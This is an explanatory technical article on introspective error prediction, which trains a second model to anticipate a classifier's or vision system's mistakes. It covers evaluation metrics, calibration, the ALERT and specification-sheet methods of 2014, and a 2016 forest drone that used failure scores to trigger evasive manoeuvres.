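# Introspective error prediction: training a second predictor to anticipate where a classifier will be wrong

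## What it means to predict a classifier's mistakes

Introspective error prediction is a machine learning technique in which a second model estimates, for each input, whether a classifier's answer is wrong. A classifier is a program that assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as digits for scanned images or vehicle types for GPS tracks. The second model outputs a warning but does not correct the answer. The surrounding system can then pass the case to a person, fall back on a slower method, or withhold the answer (abstention).

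In introspective error prediction, an ordinary trained model, the error predictor, predicts the mistakes of another model, the base classifier. The name comes from robotics and doesn't imply self-awareness. Closely related work is called failure prediction, misclassification detection or selective classification. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of abstention to papers by Chow and Hellman in 1970. Most error predictors output only a score, though some recent ones consist of readable rules.

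### From answers to error labels

Most current classifiers are neural networks, and nearly all of these compute one raw score per class, then use the softmax function to turn the scores into probabilities. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest probability, and that probability is the simplest measure of its confidence. An answer with confidence 0.67 does not necessarily have a 67% chance of being right. Doubling the raw scores to 4, 2 and 0 does not change the answer but raises the confidence to 0.87.

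To build an error predictor, a team runs the trained classifier on examples with known true classes. Each wrong answer gets the error label 1 and each right answer gets 0. These labels are the error predictor's training target. An error label depends on both the example and the classifier, so retraining the classifier can change a cat photograph's error label even though its true class stays the same.

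The simplest design gives the second model only the raw input. Such a predictor works with any classifier and can reject an input before the classifier runs, but it has to predict where the classifier fails without access to the classifier's output. Hendrickx and colleagues found only a handful of systems that use this design to catch ambiguous cases.

A predictor can instead take the classifier's output probabilities. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) describes one that feeds all the probabilities, not just the largest, into boosted decision trees. Two answers with the same top probability may differ in how the rest spreads over the other classes, and the trees can learn from that difference. A predictor can also read the network's internal activations. *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (2026) does this for a model that outlines tumours in scans. It expresses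 the internal state as scores on a list of concepts, then trains a simple classifier on those scores to separate failures from successes. The weight on each concept gives some indication of why this classifier flagged a failure.

Other models can also provide evidence that a classifier is wrong. If several classifiers disagree about an input, at least one of them is wrong. In *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared confidence levels in networks that recognise human actions from several sources, such as video frames and a map of the motion between frames. On all four of their datasets, the combined network was less confident than a classifier using only one source much more often when the combined network's answer was wrong than when it was right.

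The error labels can also come from different sources. The most readily available is the data that trained the base classifier, since the true classes are already there. The tree-based predictor gets its labels this way. But a well-fitted classifier makes few mistakes on its training examples, so the second model may have little to learn from. Held-out data, meaning labelled examples that the classifier did not train on, gives a fairer sample of its mistakes, but those examples could have been used to improve the classifier. The tumour system uses both training and validation sets. Labels can also come from using the classifier. For example, another sensor or a collision may reveal a moment later that a robot's earlier answer was wrong.

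### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a base classifier makes 1,000 predictions and gets 200 of them wrong. An error predictor flags 150 predictions as suspect, and 120 of those are wrong. The other 30 are false alarms. The 850 unflagged predictions include 80 errors and 770 right answers.

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, 200 of them wrong, and the error predictor flags 150, of which 120 are wrong. Error precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, here 120/150 = 0.80. Error recall is the share of wrong predictions that the predictor flags, here 120/200 = 0.60. Error F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.80 × 0.60 / (0.80 + 0.60) ≈ 0.69. If the system withholds every flagged answer, its accuracy on the rest is 770/850 ≈ 0.906, compared with 0.80 without an error predictor.

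The predictor in the example raises accuracy to 0.906, about three quarters of the way from chance to the best possible result for 150 refusals. Flagging 150 predictions at random would leave accuracy at about 0.80. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses an upper bound in which a perfect ordering refuses wrong answers first. With 150 flags, a perfect predictor would flag only errors, leaving 50 errors among 850 answers and an accuracy of 0.941.

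Accuracy is a poor measure of an error predictor. The predictor in the example is right about 890 of the 1,000 predictions, but one that never flags anything would be right about 800. Error precision can also mislead, because it falls as the base classifier makes fewer errors, even if the predictor catches the same share of errors and raises false alarms at the same rate. The example's predictor catches 60% of errors and flags 3.75% of right answers. With a better classifier that makes only 50 errors in 1,000 predictions, it would flag 30 wrong answers and about 36 right ones, so its error precision would be below one half.

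### Measuring the order of the answers

All these figures depend on the threshold the designer sets for flagging an answer. To compare error predictors without fixing a threshold, researchers look at how each one ranks the answers from most to least trustworthy.

The most common such measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The example has 800 × 200 = 160,000 such pairs, so an AUROC of 0.90 would mean that the score orders 144,000 of them correctly. Random scores would give about 0.50. AUROC depends only on this order, not on how many mistakes the classifier makes. Some methods change the base classifier while adding the error score, and Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*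 that such a method can raise AUROC while making the classifier worse, if the new mistakes are easy to spot.

The risk–coverage curve also depends on the classifier's accuracy. It plots the error rate among the remaining answers as the system refuses more of them, starting with the least trusted. For the example classifier, the curve starts at 0.20, when the system has refused nothing. It would fall to zero after the system refused a fifth of the inputs if the answers were ranked perfectly, and would stay flat if they were ranked randomly. The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, and lower is better.

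That area also has a flaw. When the system has refused nearly all inputs, one wrong answer among the few it accepts produces a very high error rate, so the total depends heavily on a handful of very confident mistakes. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing the undetected errors by all inputs instead of by the accepted ones. In the example, that gives 80 of 1,000, or 0.080, instead of 80 of 850, or 0.094. In the paper's comparison of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, this change substantially altered the ranking of the scores on five of the datasets.

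### The baseline: distrust low confidence

The cheapest error predictor needs no second model. It flags every answer whose classifier confidence falls below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, turned this habit into a standard of comparison by testing it on images, text and speech. Some of their results, all in per cent:

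| Task | Classifier's error rate | AUROC | Average error precision (random flags) | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7 | 97 | 48 (1.7) | 86 |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5.0 | 93 | 43 (5) | 80 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20.7 | 87 | 62 (21) | 66 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative (IMDB) | 11.9 | 82 | 36 (12) | 74 |

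The last column shows that the digit classifier's average confidence was still 86% when it was wrong, so confidence should not be taken at face value. It still ranks answers well, because right answers tended to score even higher. The fourth column, which averages error precision over all levels of error recall, shows a weaker result. On digits, the AUROC is 97 but the average error precision is only 48, because errors are so rare that even a few false alarms greatly reduce precision.

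Jaeger and colleagues compared this baseline, plain softmax confidence, with methods from four research communities on ordinary test data, corrupted images, unseen subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes. No published method beat it across that range. They also noticed that rounding can make the baseline look weaker than it is. Standard 32-bit numbers round very high probabilities to exactly 1, which erases the order among the most confident answers. For one large image network on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit numbers raised the baseline's AUROC from 86 to 95. If a new error predictor beats the rounded version by a few points, its advantage may come entirely from the rounding.

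Confidence alone can't reveal the errors a classifier makes with high confidence. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) explains how confidence loses information that could help detect them. The last layer of one widely used image network holds 768 numbers, which confidence reduces to one. Near any given input, small changes in 767 of the 768 directions barely affect confidence, so it misses whatever information about errors those directions contain. The paper's method takes the part of the internal features that the main directions of variation don't explain, measures how unusual it is for the predicted class, and combines that measure with confidence. The combination matched or improved on confidence alone in 382 of 385 comparisons under distribution shift, where the data differ from the training data. The gains are often small. They were 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points of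 AUROC in a controlled pair of networks with the same architecture, and they are generally larger when confidence alone is worse at ranking correct predictions above errors.

### Unfamiliar inputs and calibration

Error prediction differs from out-of-distribution detection, which tests whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. The two overlap when an input belongs to a class absent from the classifier's training data, because every answer the classifier can give is then wrong. Otherwise, an input's source does not determine whether the classifier is right. A classifier that separates apes from bears may correctly label a kind of ape missing from its training set, and it may fail on a blurry picture of a familiar kind.

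A classifier's confidence is an unreliable guide to whether an input is unfamiliar. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a cat–dog classifier that is shown an aeroplane. Its confidence can be high if the picture contains a feature that separates cats from dogs. An ordinary photograph with several objects in it gets low confidence because more than one label fits. When they used the classifier's uncertainty to distinguish such photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only around 0.6.

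Detectors of unfamiliar inputs do not transfer well to predicting errors. On the action-recognition datasets of Liu and colleagues, plain confidence had a higher AUROC for errors than three scores from the out-of-distribution literature on two of the four datasets, and trailed the best of them by less than half a point on the other two. Improving one ability can damage the other. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier with CutMix, a method that pastes patches of one training picture into another. The network became slightly more accurate and better at recognising that handwritten digits were outside its task, but its risk–coverage result on ordinary test images got worse. They recommend two separate scores, each with its own threshold, one for whether the input belongs to the task and one for whether to trust the answer.

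A classifier is perfectly calibrated if exactly 80% of its answers with confidence 0.8 are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. Calibration matters when a person or a program reads the confidence as a probability, but it does not separate right answers from wrong ones. The classifier in the worked example is right 80% of the time, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.80 would make it perfectly calibrated with an AUROC of only 0.50. Conversely, if a score ranks every right answer above every wrong one, halving all its values ruins the calibration but leaves the ranking perfect.

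Recalibration, the usual remedy for overconfidence, does little for error prediction. Rabanser and Papernot show that if an adjustment keeps the scores in the same order, the system refuses the same answers at a given refusal rate, so its accuracy on the rest does not change. The most popular method, temperature scaling, divides all raw scores by a constant before the softmax step. With more than two classes this can change the order slightly, but in their tests of three networks on CIFAR-100 it improved calibration and left the shortfall from a perfect order largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced that shortfall the most, because the average adds new evidence and reorders the answers.

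## Judging failure from the image alone: two systems of 2014

Like averaging several networks, examining the image itself can provide evidence that a classifier's own confidence lacks, since a dark or cluttered picture is likely to cause trouble. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*, trained a model called ALERT to score an image for how well a particular vision program will handle it. Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh (2014), in *Towards Transparent Systems*, instead produced a "specification sheet", a readable list of the circumstances in which a classifier tends to fail. Ali Farhadi and Devi Parikh worked on both papers. The vision programs they tested are long out of date, but both designs have reappeared in later work.

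Both papers cite an earlier error predictor for human pose estimation, in which a program draws a stick figure over each person in a picture. In *Has My Algorithm Succeeded?*, Jammalamadaka, Zisserman and colleagues (2012) trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary, to tell good stick figures from bad ones. It used 59 numbers. Ten described the window around the person, including its overlap with neighbouring people and how much of it lay outside the picture. The other 49 came from the pose program's output, and most measured how widely its probabilities spread over the possible positions of each body part.

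For four pose programs, the evaluator's AUROC was 90.0, 91.6, 83.0 and 81.5, against 56.2, 81.6, 76.5 and 78.4 for the programs' own scores. These figures include windows with no person in them. On windows that did contain a person, the evaluator scored about 3 to 6 points lower but still beat all four programs' own scores. The authors attribute the large gap for the first program to the crude way it picks its best pose. The evaluator needs the pose program's output, and most of its features make sense only for poses, whereas ALERT needs neither that output nor pose-specific features.

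### How ALERT works

ALERT learns to predict how well a vision program (the base system, since most of the programs in the paper are not classifiers) will do on an image. It is trained on the base system's results for a set of images with known answers. Its inputs are 14 general-purpose descriptions of each image, covering features such as colour, texture, edge directions, straight lines and overall layout. ALERT is a support vector machine when the base system's answer is simply right or wrong, and a support vector regressor, which predicts a number, when the answer can be partly right. Because it uses only the image, ALERT can reject an image before a slow base system runs.

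Zhang and colleagues used the same 14 descriptions for every task in this table, with half the images for training and half for testing:

| Task | Images | What ALERT predicts | Base system's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling every pixel (segmentation), robot camera | Outdoor scenes, 8 labels | Share of pixels labelled correctly | Spread of the label probabilities |
| Segmentation, PASCAL benchmark | Varied photographs, 20 categories and background | Accuracy, or overlap with the true regions | Average score of the segments |
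| Vanishing points, where parallel lines seem to meet | 301 indoor scenes | Distance from the true lines | Share of lines that fit no vanishing point |
| Camera focal length and rotation | 519 bedrooms and living rooms | Error in each quantity | None |
| How memorable a picture is | 2,222 photographs | Relative error of the score | None |

Zhang and colleagues respond to the objection that if a model can learn where the base system fails, its designers could have used the same information to improve it. They reply that some vision programs involve no learning, such as their vanishing-point program, which just groups lines. In segmentation, knowing that one answer is wrong gives little help in finding the right one, because there are so many possible answers. A yes-or-no classifier is a harder case, because if "yes" is wrong, the answer must be "no". Even there, ALERT can flag images on which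 the classifier is unreliable but not consistently wrong, such as black-and-white photographs for a classifier that looks for red. The memorability test gives the objection some support, because the base system used many of the same image features as ALERT, and ALERT improved on random refusals by less than it did in the other tests.

### Refusals and points

The paper proposes two ways to measure such a predictor. One is a curve of the base system's accuracy against the share of images it answers, starting with those ALERT rates most reliable. Zhang and colleagues call this share the declaration rate, although they define that term as the share refused. For tasks such as estimating vanishing points, they plot average error instead of accuracy, which makes the plot very similar to the risk–coverage curve.

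ALERT beat random refusals on all the tasks. Where the base system had its own confidence score, that score often beat ALERT, and adding the two scores worked better than using either alone. The image therefore contains evidence of likely failure that the confidence score doesn't capture. But if the base system can be run first, there is little reason to rely on ALERT alone.

The other measure gives the system 1 point for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal. An answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) points on average, so refusing scores better only when *p* is below one third. For tasks where accuracy is a matter of degree, Zhang and colleagues say they chose the standard for a "right" answer so that 65% of images met it. They report that ALERT multiplied the score by as much as seven.

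Those two figures are inconsistent. If 65% of the answers are right, answering everything earns 0.65 − 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.475 points per image, and a perfect error predictor could raise that only to 0.65. If 35% are right, answering everything earns 0.025 points and the maximum is 0.35, so a sevenfold gain is possible. Perhaps the paper swapped the two percentages. In that case, the sevenfold gain would bring the score to about 0.18 points per image, half of what a perfect predictor would earn.

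They also varied the penalty for a wrong answer. The best policy is to answer everything when the penalty is near zero and nothing when it is very large, so an error predictor is useful only in between. ALERT helped for penalties from 0.14 to 9 points on the most favourable of six tasks, but only from 0.41 to 0.67 on the least favourable.

### Leaving out doubtful attributes

ALERT did better against confidence when the task was recognizing attributes, which are nameable properties such as "striped" or "wearing sunglasses". The base systems were sets of yes-or-no classifiers, one per attribute, for animals, faces, scenes and objects. Zhang and colleagues tested them on categories absent from their training data. ALERT was trained to flag only confident mistakes, meaning wrong answers with a probability below 0.25 or above 0.75. On most of the four datasets, it predicted failures much better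 than the classifiers' confidence did.

They then used these warnings in zero-shot learning, which means recognising a category from a description without any training pictures of it. A zebra, for instance, is striped, black and white, and four-legged. The standard method multiplies together the probabilities that an image matches each item in the description and picks the category with the largest product. Suppose a classifier wrongly gives "striped" a probability of 0.05 for a picture of a zebra. The zebra's product is then multiplied by 0.05 and an unstriped animal's by 0.95, a 19-fold disadvantage for the zebra. An unsure answer of 0.5 doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies every product by the same amount.

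With ALERT, the system leaves out the attributes flagged as unreliable for a given image. On average it dropped 12 of 85 attributes for animals, 12 of 73 for faces, 32 of 102 for scenes and 7 of 64 for objects. Recognition improved on all four datasets, most on faces, and it improved more than when the system dropped the least confident attributes or those with the worst overall accuracy. Dropping the least confident attributes helped less because they have little effect on the product.

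This version of ALERT takes the outputs of the attribute classifiers as input instead of the image, so the classifiers have to run first. It also learned from labelled images of categories that were in neither the classifiers' training data nor the final test. The gain therefore came from learning how these classifiers fail on new categories, which required extra labelled data.

### Writing a specification sheet

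ALERT outputs a score but no reason for it. A person can look through the rejected images by hand and find patterns, such as harsh shadows in the robot's pictures or bedroom photographs with the ceiling cropped out. Bansal and colleagues automated this step for two image classifiers, one that recognised 60 celebrities with 55% accuracy and one that recognised 37 animal species with 40% accuracy.

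They ran each classifier on images outside its training data and separated the mistakes from the correct answers. Each image had a list of yes-or-no attributes, 73 for faces and 85 for animals. Paid online workers labeled the face attributes for each celebrity, not for each photograph, so the labels could not show that a particular picture was blurry.

The method first sorts the mistakes into groups with similar attributes. For each group it trains a logistic regression, which gives every attribute a weight, adds up the weights for an image and turns the sum into a probability. This regression has to tell the group's mistakes apart from the images the classifier got right. Training maximises

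Σ log *p* − α Σ |*w*|,

where *p* is the probability given to the correct side for each image, *w* runs over the attribute weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero. The few that remain form the description: a positive weight means "has this attribute" and a negative one means "does not have it".

Each mistake then moves to the group whose regression gives it the highest score, and training starts again. The process settled after 3.6 rounds on average. In each round, the method also scales the chosen attributes by how common they are in the group, so that the description fits most of the group's images. A variant splits each group further, which gives a tree of failure modes.

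One animal sheet lists four cases in which the classifier tends to fail:

- The animal lives in forests, not fields, and has no tough skin, bulbous body or hooves.
- The animal is small, has padded feet and is not strong.
- The animal is small and not strong.
- The animal is slow and has no paws.

The list of cases summarises weighted sums, unlike the exact logical rules that later researchers learned for GPS tracks. If the cases were strict rules, the second would be redundant, because every animal that fits it also fits the third.

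### How well the sheets predict mistakes

Bansal and colleagues generated about 91,000 candidate sheets with different settings. For each of 21 levels of error recall, they kept the one with the highest error precision on separate validation images. The table gives the area under the curve of error precision against error recall, where higher is better:

| Method | Faces | Animals |
|---|---|---|
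| Random flags | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A person who follows a sheet without mistakes | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Boosted decision trees on the classifier's input features | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Classifier confidence | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| All 21 sheets plus classifier confidence | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Only the method in the second row lets a person read the whole basis for the warning, and it performs well below plain confidence. The paper argues that the two should not be compared, since confidence explains nothing. But someone who only wants to know when to distrust an answer would lose that much performance by choosing the readable method.

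The last row, which supports the paper's claim to beat classifier confidence, comes from a different kind of system. A program estimates the attributes from the image, computes a probability for every group on all 21 sheets, adds the classifier's confidence and passes everything to further support vector machines. A person can no longer follow the process, and on animals it only ties with confidence. The gain on faces seems to be real. Bansal and colleagues tested whether the extra images would have been more useful for training the classifier itself, but retraining it on them did not make its confidence any better at predicting mistakes.

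They also plotted accuracy against frequency of use, the same curve ALERT used. In *Supplementary Material for Towards Transparent Systems* (2014), the area under this curve for faces was 0.70 with classifier confidence, 0.74 with the combined sheets and 0.88 with perfect flags. The sheets therefore closed a little over a fifth of the gap between classifier confidence and perfect flags for faces, and about a tenth for animals.

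A separate test checked whether untrained online workers could understand the descriptions. They saw 24 failure modes from each domain and decided whether images fitted them. Ten workers judged each image, and their majority was right 85% of the time for faces and 74% for animals, where guessing would give 50%. This shows that people can match a description to an image, but not that they can predict the classifier's mistakes, which depends on how good the description is. Using a sheet is also slow, since a plain list for faces had about 11 failure modes with 7 attributes each. The tree version cut that to about 10 modes with 4 attributes each.

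ALERT takes less work to set up than a specification sheet because it needs only images and a record of how well the base system did on them. A sheet also needs a list of useful attributes and someone to label them, but a person can use it before there is any image to judge, while ALERT needs an existing image. For example, a buyer can use the sheet to reject a face recognition app that does badly on the people it will mostly be used on, and a developer can collect more training pictures of a group identified in the sheet.

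### What later work took up

Robotics researchers were the main users of ALERT's approach. The 2021 survey *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* traces this use to a 2016 drone navigation system, which also reused ALERT's curve. *Towards Interpretable Vision Systems* (2017), Peng Zhang's thesis, extended the idea to choosing among several vision programs from the image alone, without running any of them. ALERT's image features are the same for every task, but it is trained to predict one program's accuracy, so a new program needs a newly trained ALERT. *Failing to Learn* (2017) is therefore only partly right to describe ALERT as a measure of how difficult an image is for any algorithm.

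The idea behind specification sheets also returned, with less manual labelling, in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020). The researchers took attributes from inside a second neural network and used small decision trees to find the ones linked to mistakes. The classifier they studied got 31% of purse pictures wrong overall, and 42% wrong when a feature that seemed to represent a buckle was weak. This could help a developer decide what to fix, but a weak buckle feature would be a poor warning of error, because 58% of the flagged answers would be right. Singla and colleagues state that their aim is to guide engineers, not to predict failures.

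*PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) uses a tagging model to label the contents of each picture, then searches for combinations of tags that go with low accuracy. One classifier was 86% accurate on apes, but only 42% accurate when the picture showed a black ape hanging from a branch. The method keeps a combination only if removing any tag from it clearly raises the classifier's accuracy, which rules out combinations with redundant tags. The search took under five minutes on 88,400 images and found 132 failure modes. Each one applies to pictures whose true class is already known, so it cannot directly warn of an error on a new picture.

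Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *What could go wrong?*, looked for failure modes without needing true labels. They split images into easy and hard ones by the model's confidence, grouped similar images, and picked sentences that fitted a hard group better than they fitted the most similar easy group. The method can miss confident mistakes, because it counts those images as easy. With true labels, it can split the images by actual performance instead.

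In *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025) combined a score for each image with readable reasons. Their system uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text, and a language model's list of visual features for each class, such as "humps on back" for a camel. If each class has 25 features, the system finds the 25 across all classes that best match the picture. Its confidence is the share of those 25 that belong to the predicted class. If the 25 include features of several classes, they show which classes the model may be confusing.

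On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, with the threshold set to accept 95% of right answers, the system using this score also accepted 69.2% of wrong ones, compared with 72.9% for the plain confidence of a CLIP classifier that uses only class names. The AUROC rose from 79.4 to 80.8, but averaging the scores of each class's features and using ordinary confidence gave the same 80.8.

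## Introspective perception on a forest drone, 2016

*Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) applied ALERT's approach to a small drone that flew between trees using a single forward-facing camera. Martial Hebert, who co-wrote the ALERT paper, also worked on this system, which later robotics papers cite as the model for introspective prediction. A neural network estimated from the video how likely the drone's vision program was to misjudge the scene. When the estimate was high, the drone left its course and moved sideways for a few seconds. It flew about 1,000 m on average before a pilot had to step in. The evidence is weaker for the paper's more general claim that judging the input works better than relying on the vision program's own uncertainty.

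### How "introspection" changed its meaning

Daftry and colleagues trace the term "introspection" to Aaron Morris's 2007 thesis, *Robotic Introspection for Exploration and Mapping of Subterranean Environments*. Morris's robots explored mines and tunnels and monitored their own operating state so that they could react to failing hardware or to software built on a wrong assumption. The term had already appeared in 2006 in *Robot Introspection through Learned Hidden Markov Models*, in which Fox, Ghallab and colleagues used sensor records to learn a model of what a robot was doing at each moment of a task, such as avoiding an obstacle.

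*Introspective Classification for Robot Perception* (Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues, 2015) calls a classifier introspective if it is confident when it is right and makes its mistakes only with high uncertainty. Suppose that for a self-driving car, hitting a pedestrian is three times as bad as a needless stop. If the probability that someone is in the way is *p*, the expected harm is 3*p* from driving on and 1 − *p* from stopping, so the car should drive on only when *p* is below 0.25. A classifier that gives a real pedestrian a probability of 0.4 is wrong but does no harm, because the car still stops. If it gives 0.05, the car drives on and hits the pedestrian.

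This kind of introspection is a property of the classifier itself and needs no second model. Grimmett and colleagues compared classifiers that use one boundary between two classes, such as support vector machines, with classifiers that average over many plausible boundaries. The plausible boundaries agree near the training examples and diverge far from them, so the averaged prediction moves towards 50–50 on unfamiliar inputs. In tests on road signs, traffic lights, cars and pedestrians, the averaging classifiers' uncertainty tended to be more appropriate.

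Daftry and colleagues kept the aim of knowing when not to trust an answer, but gave the job to a separate model that sees only the camera's input and has no access to the vision program's internal state. Later researchers adopted this meaning of introspection, and *IVOA* (2019), a paper on obstacle avoidance, calls training a second model the more rigorous approach. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2017) still used an older sense in *Robot Introspection with Bayesian Nonparametric Vector Autoregressive Hidden Markov Models*, where introspection means that a robot understands what it is doing at all times. Research on language models uses a stricter definition. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) requires an accurate description of an internal state that the model could not have inferred from its own earlier outputs.

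### From one camera to 78 paths

The base system estimates depth, so it isn't a classifier in the usual sense. A computer on the ground receives the drone's video and lines up each new frame with earlier ones. The program estimates how far away each part of the scene is from how much its pixels shift between frames, using only pixels that shift enough to measure. This method is called direct visual odometry.

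A planner then lays 78 candidate flight paths, each 5 m long, over the map. It scores each path on collision risk and progress towards the goal, and the drone starts to follow the best one. The planner repeats this as new images arrive.

In *Robust Monocular Flight in Cluttered Outdoor Environments*, an earlier paper on the same drone, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) point out that overestimating the distance to a tree can make the drone crash, while underestimating it only makes the drone dodge an obstacle that isn't there.

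### Training the failure score

To get training targets without labelling video by hand, the team flew the drone with a stereo camera, whose two lenses measure depth more reliably than one. They ran the planner on the single-camera and stereo depth maps and recorded which paths it classified as safe or blocked with each. The target for a frame is the share of paths classified the same way with both maps. For example, if 70 of 78 paths match, the target is 0.90.

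This target counts every path equally, which makes it a poor measure of danger. Suppose the single-camera map misses a tree that blocks four paths but is otherwise correct. The frame scores 74/78, or 0.95, although the drone will crash if it picks one of those four. A map that wrongly shows obstacles across 20 clear paths scores only 0.74, although the likely result is a detour.

The error predictor has two streams, each similar to AlexNet, an image network from 2012. One stream takes a single frame, where over-exposure is visible. The other takes optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture moved over several consecutive frames, which shows sudden turns. A final layer combines the two streams, and a linear support vector machine turns its output into a score from 0 to 1, where higher means less reliable. Because the forest dataset was small for training such a network, the team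 first trained the frame stream on ImageNet and the flow stream on about 20,000 clips of human actions.

The paper describes the last step as regression on a performance measure. *Supervised Learning of Corrective Maneuvers for Vision-Based Autonomous Flight* (Saxena, 2017), a thesis on the same drone, instead describes a yes-or-no target, where a frame counts as a failure if the two sets of path verdicts differ too much. This changes what the alarm threshold of 0.5 means. Under regression on the share of misjudged paths, 0.5 would mean that the network predicts half of them to be wrong. With a yes-or-no target, it is the midpoint between "failure" and "no failure", and a separate cutoff determines how much the verdicts must differ for a frame to count as a failure.

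The dataset has 60,000 images from several places, in summer and winter. The team trained on 50,000 and tested on the other 10,000, keeping contiguous stretches of video together. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a random split would have put near-copies of the training images into the test set. The results are still weak evidence of how the predictor would do outside this kind of forest.

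In flight, a score above 0.5 triggers an emergency manoeuvre. For three seconds the drone moves parallel to the image plane without turning, and normal planning resumes once the score improves. The team designed these movements by hand to work around two known weaknesses of the depth program, rotation and bad exposure.

### The contest with depth variance

Daftry and colleagues tested the score with ALERT's curve, but used average depth error in metres instead of accuracy. They compared the score with the depth program's own uncertainty, which they took to be the variance of its depth estimates averaged over all pixels.

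They ran this comparison for three depth estimators: visual odometry, a neural network that predicts depth from a single image, and an older regression method from *Vision and Learning for Deliberative Monocular Cluttered Flight* (Dey, Shankar and colleagues, 2014). The introspection model beat the variance score on all three. For the regression method, which had the largest errors, the variance score did little better than refusing at random. The paper shows these results only as curves. *Towards Scalable Visual Navigation of Micro Aerial Vehicles* (Daftry, 2016), a thesis with the same experiments, plots the errors on axes that run to 2 m for visual odometry, 6 m for the neural network and 16 m for the regression method.

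In ALERT's tests, by contrast, the base system's confidence often did better. A plausible reason is that the variance in visual odometry reflects how precisely pixels match if the program's assumptions hold. Glare or a fast turn can break those assumptions without raising the variance, but a model trained on past failures can learn to recognise both. The test measures depth error, while the introspection model learned from path verdicts, so the test favours variance, if anything.

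But the test compared a model trained on 50,000 labelled images with a single number that involved no training, so it can't separate the benefit of looking at the input from the benefit of learning from past errors. A stronger baseline would be a second model trained on the same labels but given the depth program's internal data, such as the full map of variances, the number of pixels with a usable depth, and the mismatch left after the program aligns two frames. Daftry and colleagues expected a combination of input and confidence to work best, as it had for ALERT, but did not test one. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) later compared a learned predictor with stronger measures of uncertainty, including ensembles of networks.

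The result supports the claim that, for depth estimation in this forest, a trained image model ranked failures better than average variance did. The paper concludes more broadly that introspection from raw sensor data is more effective than the uncertainty of "model-based classifiers", but none of the three base systems was a classifier, and the comparison did not include the averaging classifiers of Grimmett and colleagues.

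The paper also calls its method "system-agnostic". As with ALERT, that is true of the recipe but not of the trained predictor.

### Judging a frame before the depth program runs

Daftry and colleagues give several reasons to judge the input instead of the output. An image model can use the same design for every system, whereas a confidence measure has to be designed for each one. It may be possible to recognize a difficult image without being able to work out the right answer. Like ALERT, an image model can also reject a frame before the base system runs, which leaves more time to react.

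The drone gained little from this last advantage. Visual odometry builds each depth map from the previous ones, so it can't skip frames that look bad. Saxena describes the predictor as running in parallel with the depth program and producing only two scores a second, from a camera that sent 15 frames a second. In the earlier flight paper, Daftry and colleagues report that the depth program produced 15 maps a second. At 1.5 m/s the drone flew 0.75 m between scores, so a warning could easily arrive after the depth map it was about. Early rejection makes more sense for a slow base system that treats each image separately.

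A predictor that uses only the input also has no direct access to the base system's recent history. When visual odometry loses track of the camera's motion, it restarts from random depths, and its maps are poor for the next few frames, even though those frames may look ordinary. The optical flow can reveal the sharp turn that caused the loss, but the depth program's internal state shows directly that it has just restarted.

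### Distance between rescues

The flight tests took place in woods near Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, with a light tether on the drone to comply with federal regulations. The team measured the average distance flown before a pilot had to take over to prevent a crash. With introspection it was about 1,000 m, and the gain over flying without introspection was larger in dense woodland than in sparse. (The paper gives the low density as one tree per 6 × 6 m and the high density as one per 12 × 12 m, which must be the wrong way round.)

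The earlier flight paper reports an average flight distance of 580 m without introspection. That version used depth variance to make three depth maps, one from the best estimate and the others from values one standard deviation above and below it. It then chose the path with the lowest average chance of collision across all three. This increased the flight distance by up to 78% over using a single map, so depth variance was useful for choosing a path even if its average predicted failures poorly.

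The increase from 580 m to 1,000 m may rest on very few interventions, and neither paper reports how many there were. In Saxena's thesis, a later version averaged 1,232 m over roughly 4 km, which implies about three interventions. One more would have lowered the average to about 1,000 m. Another version averaged 948 m, and Saxena likened it to flying without introspection because it mostly predicted that a manoeuvre would make no difference. It still made 37 manoeuvres, so it is not a clean control, but its result suggests that the true gain from introspection could be much smaller than the increase from 580 m to 1,000 m implies.

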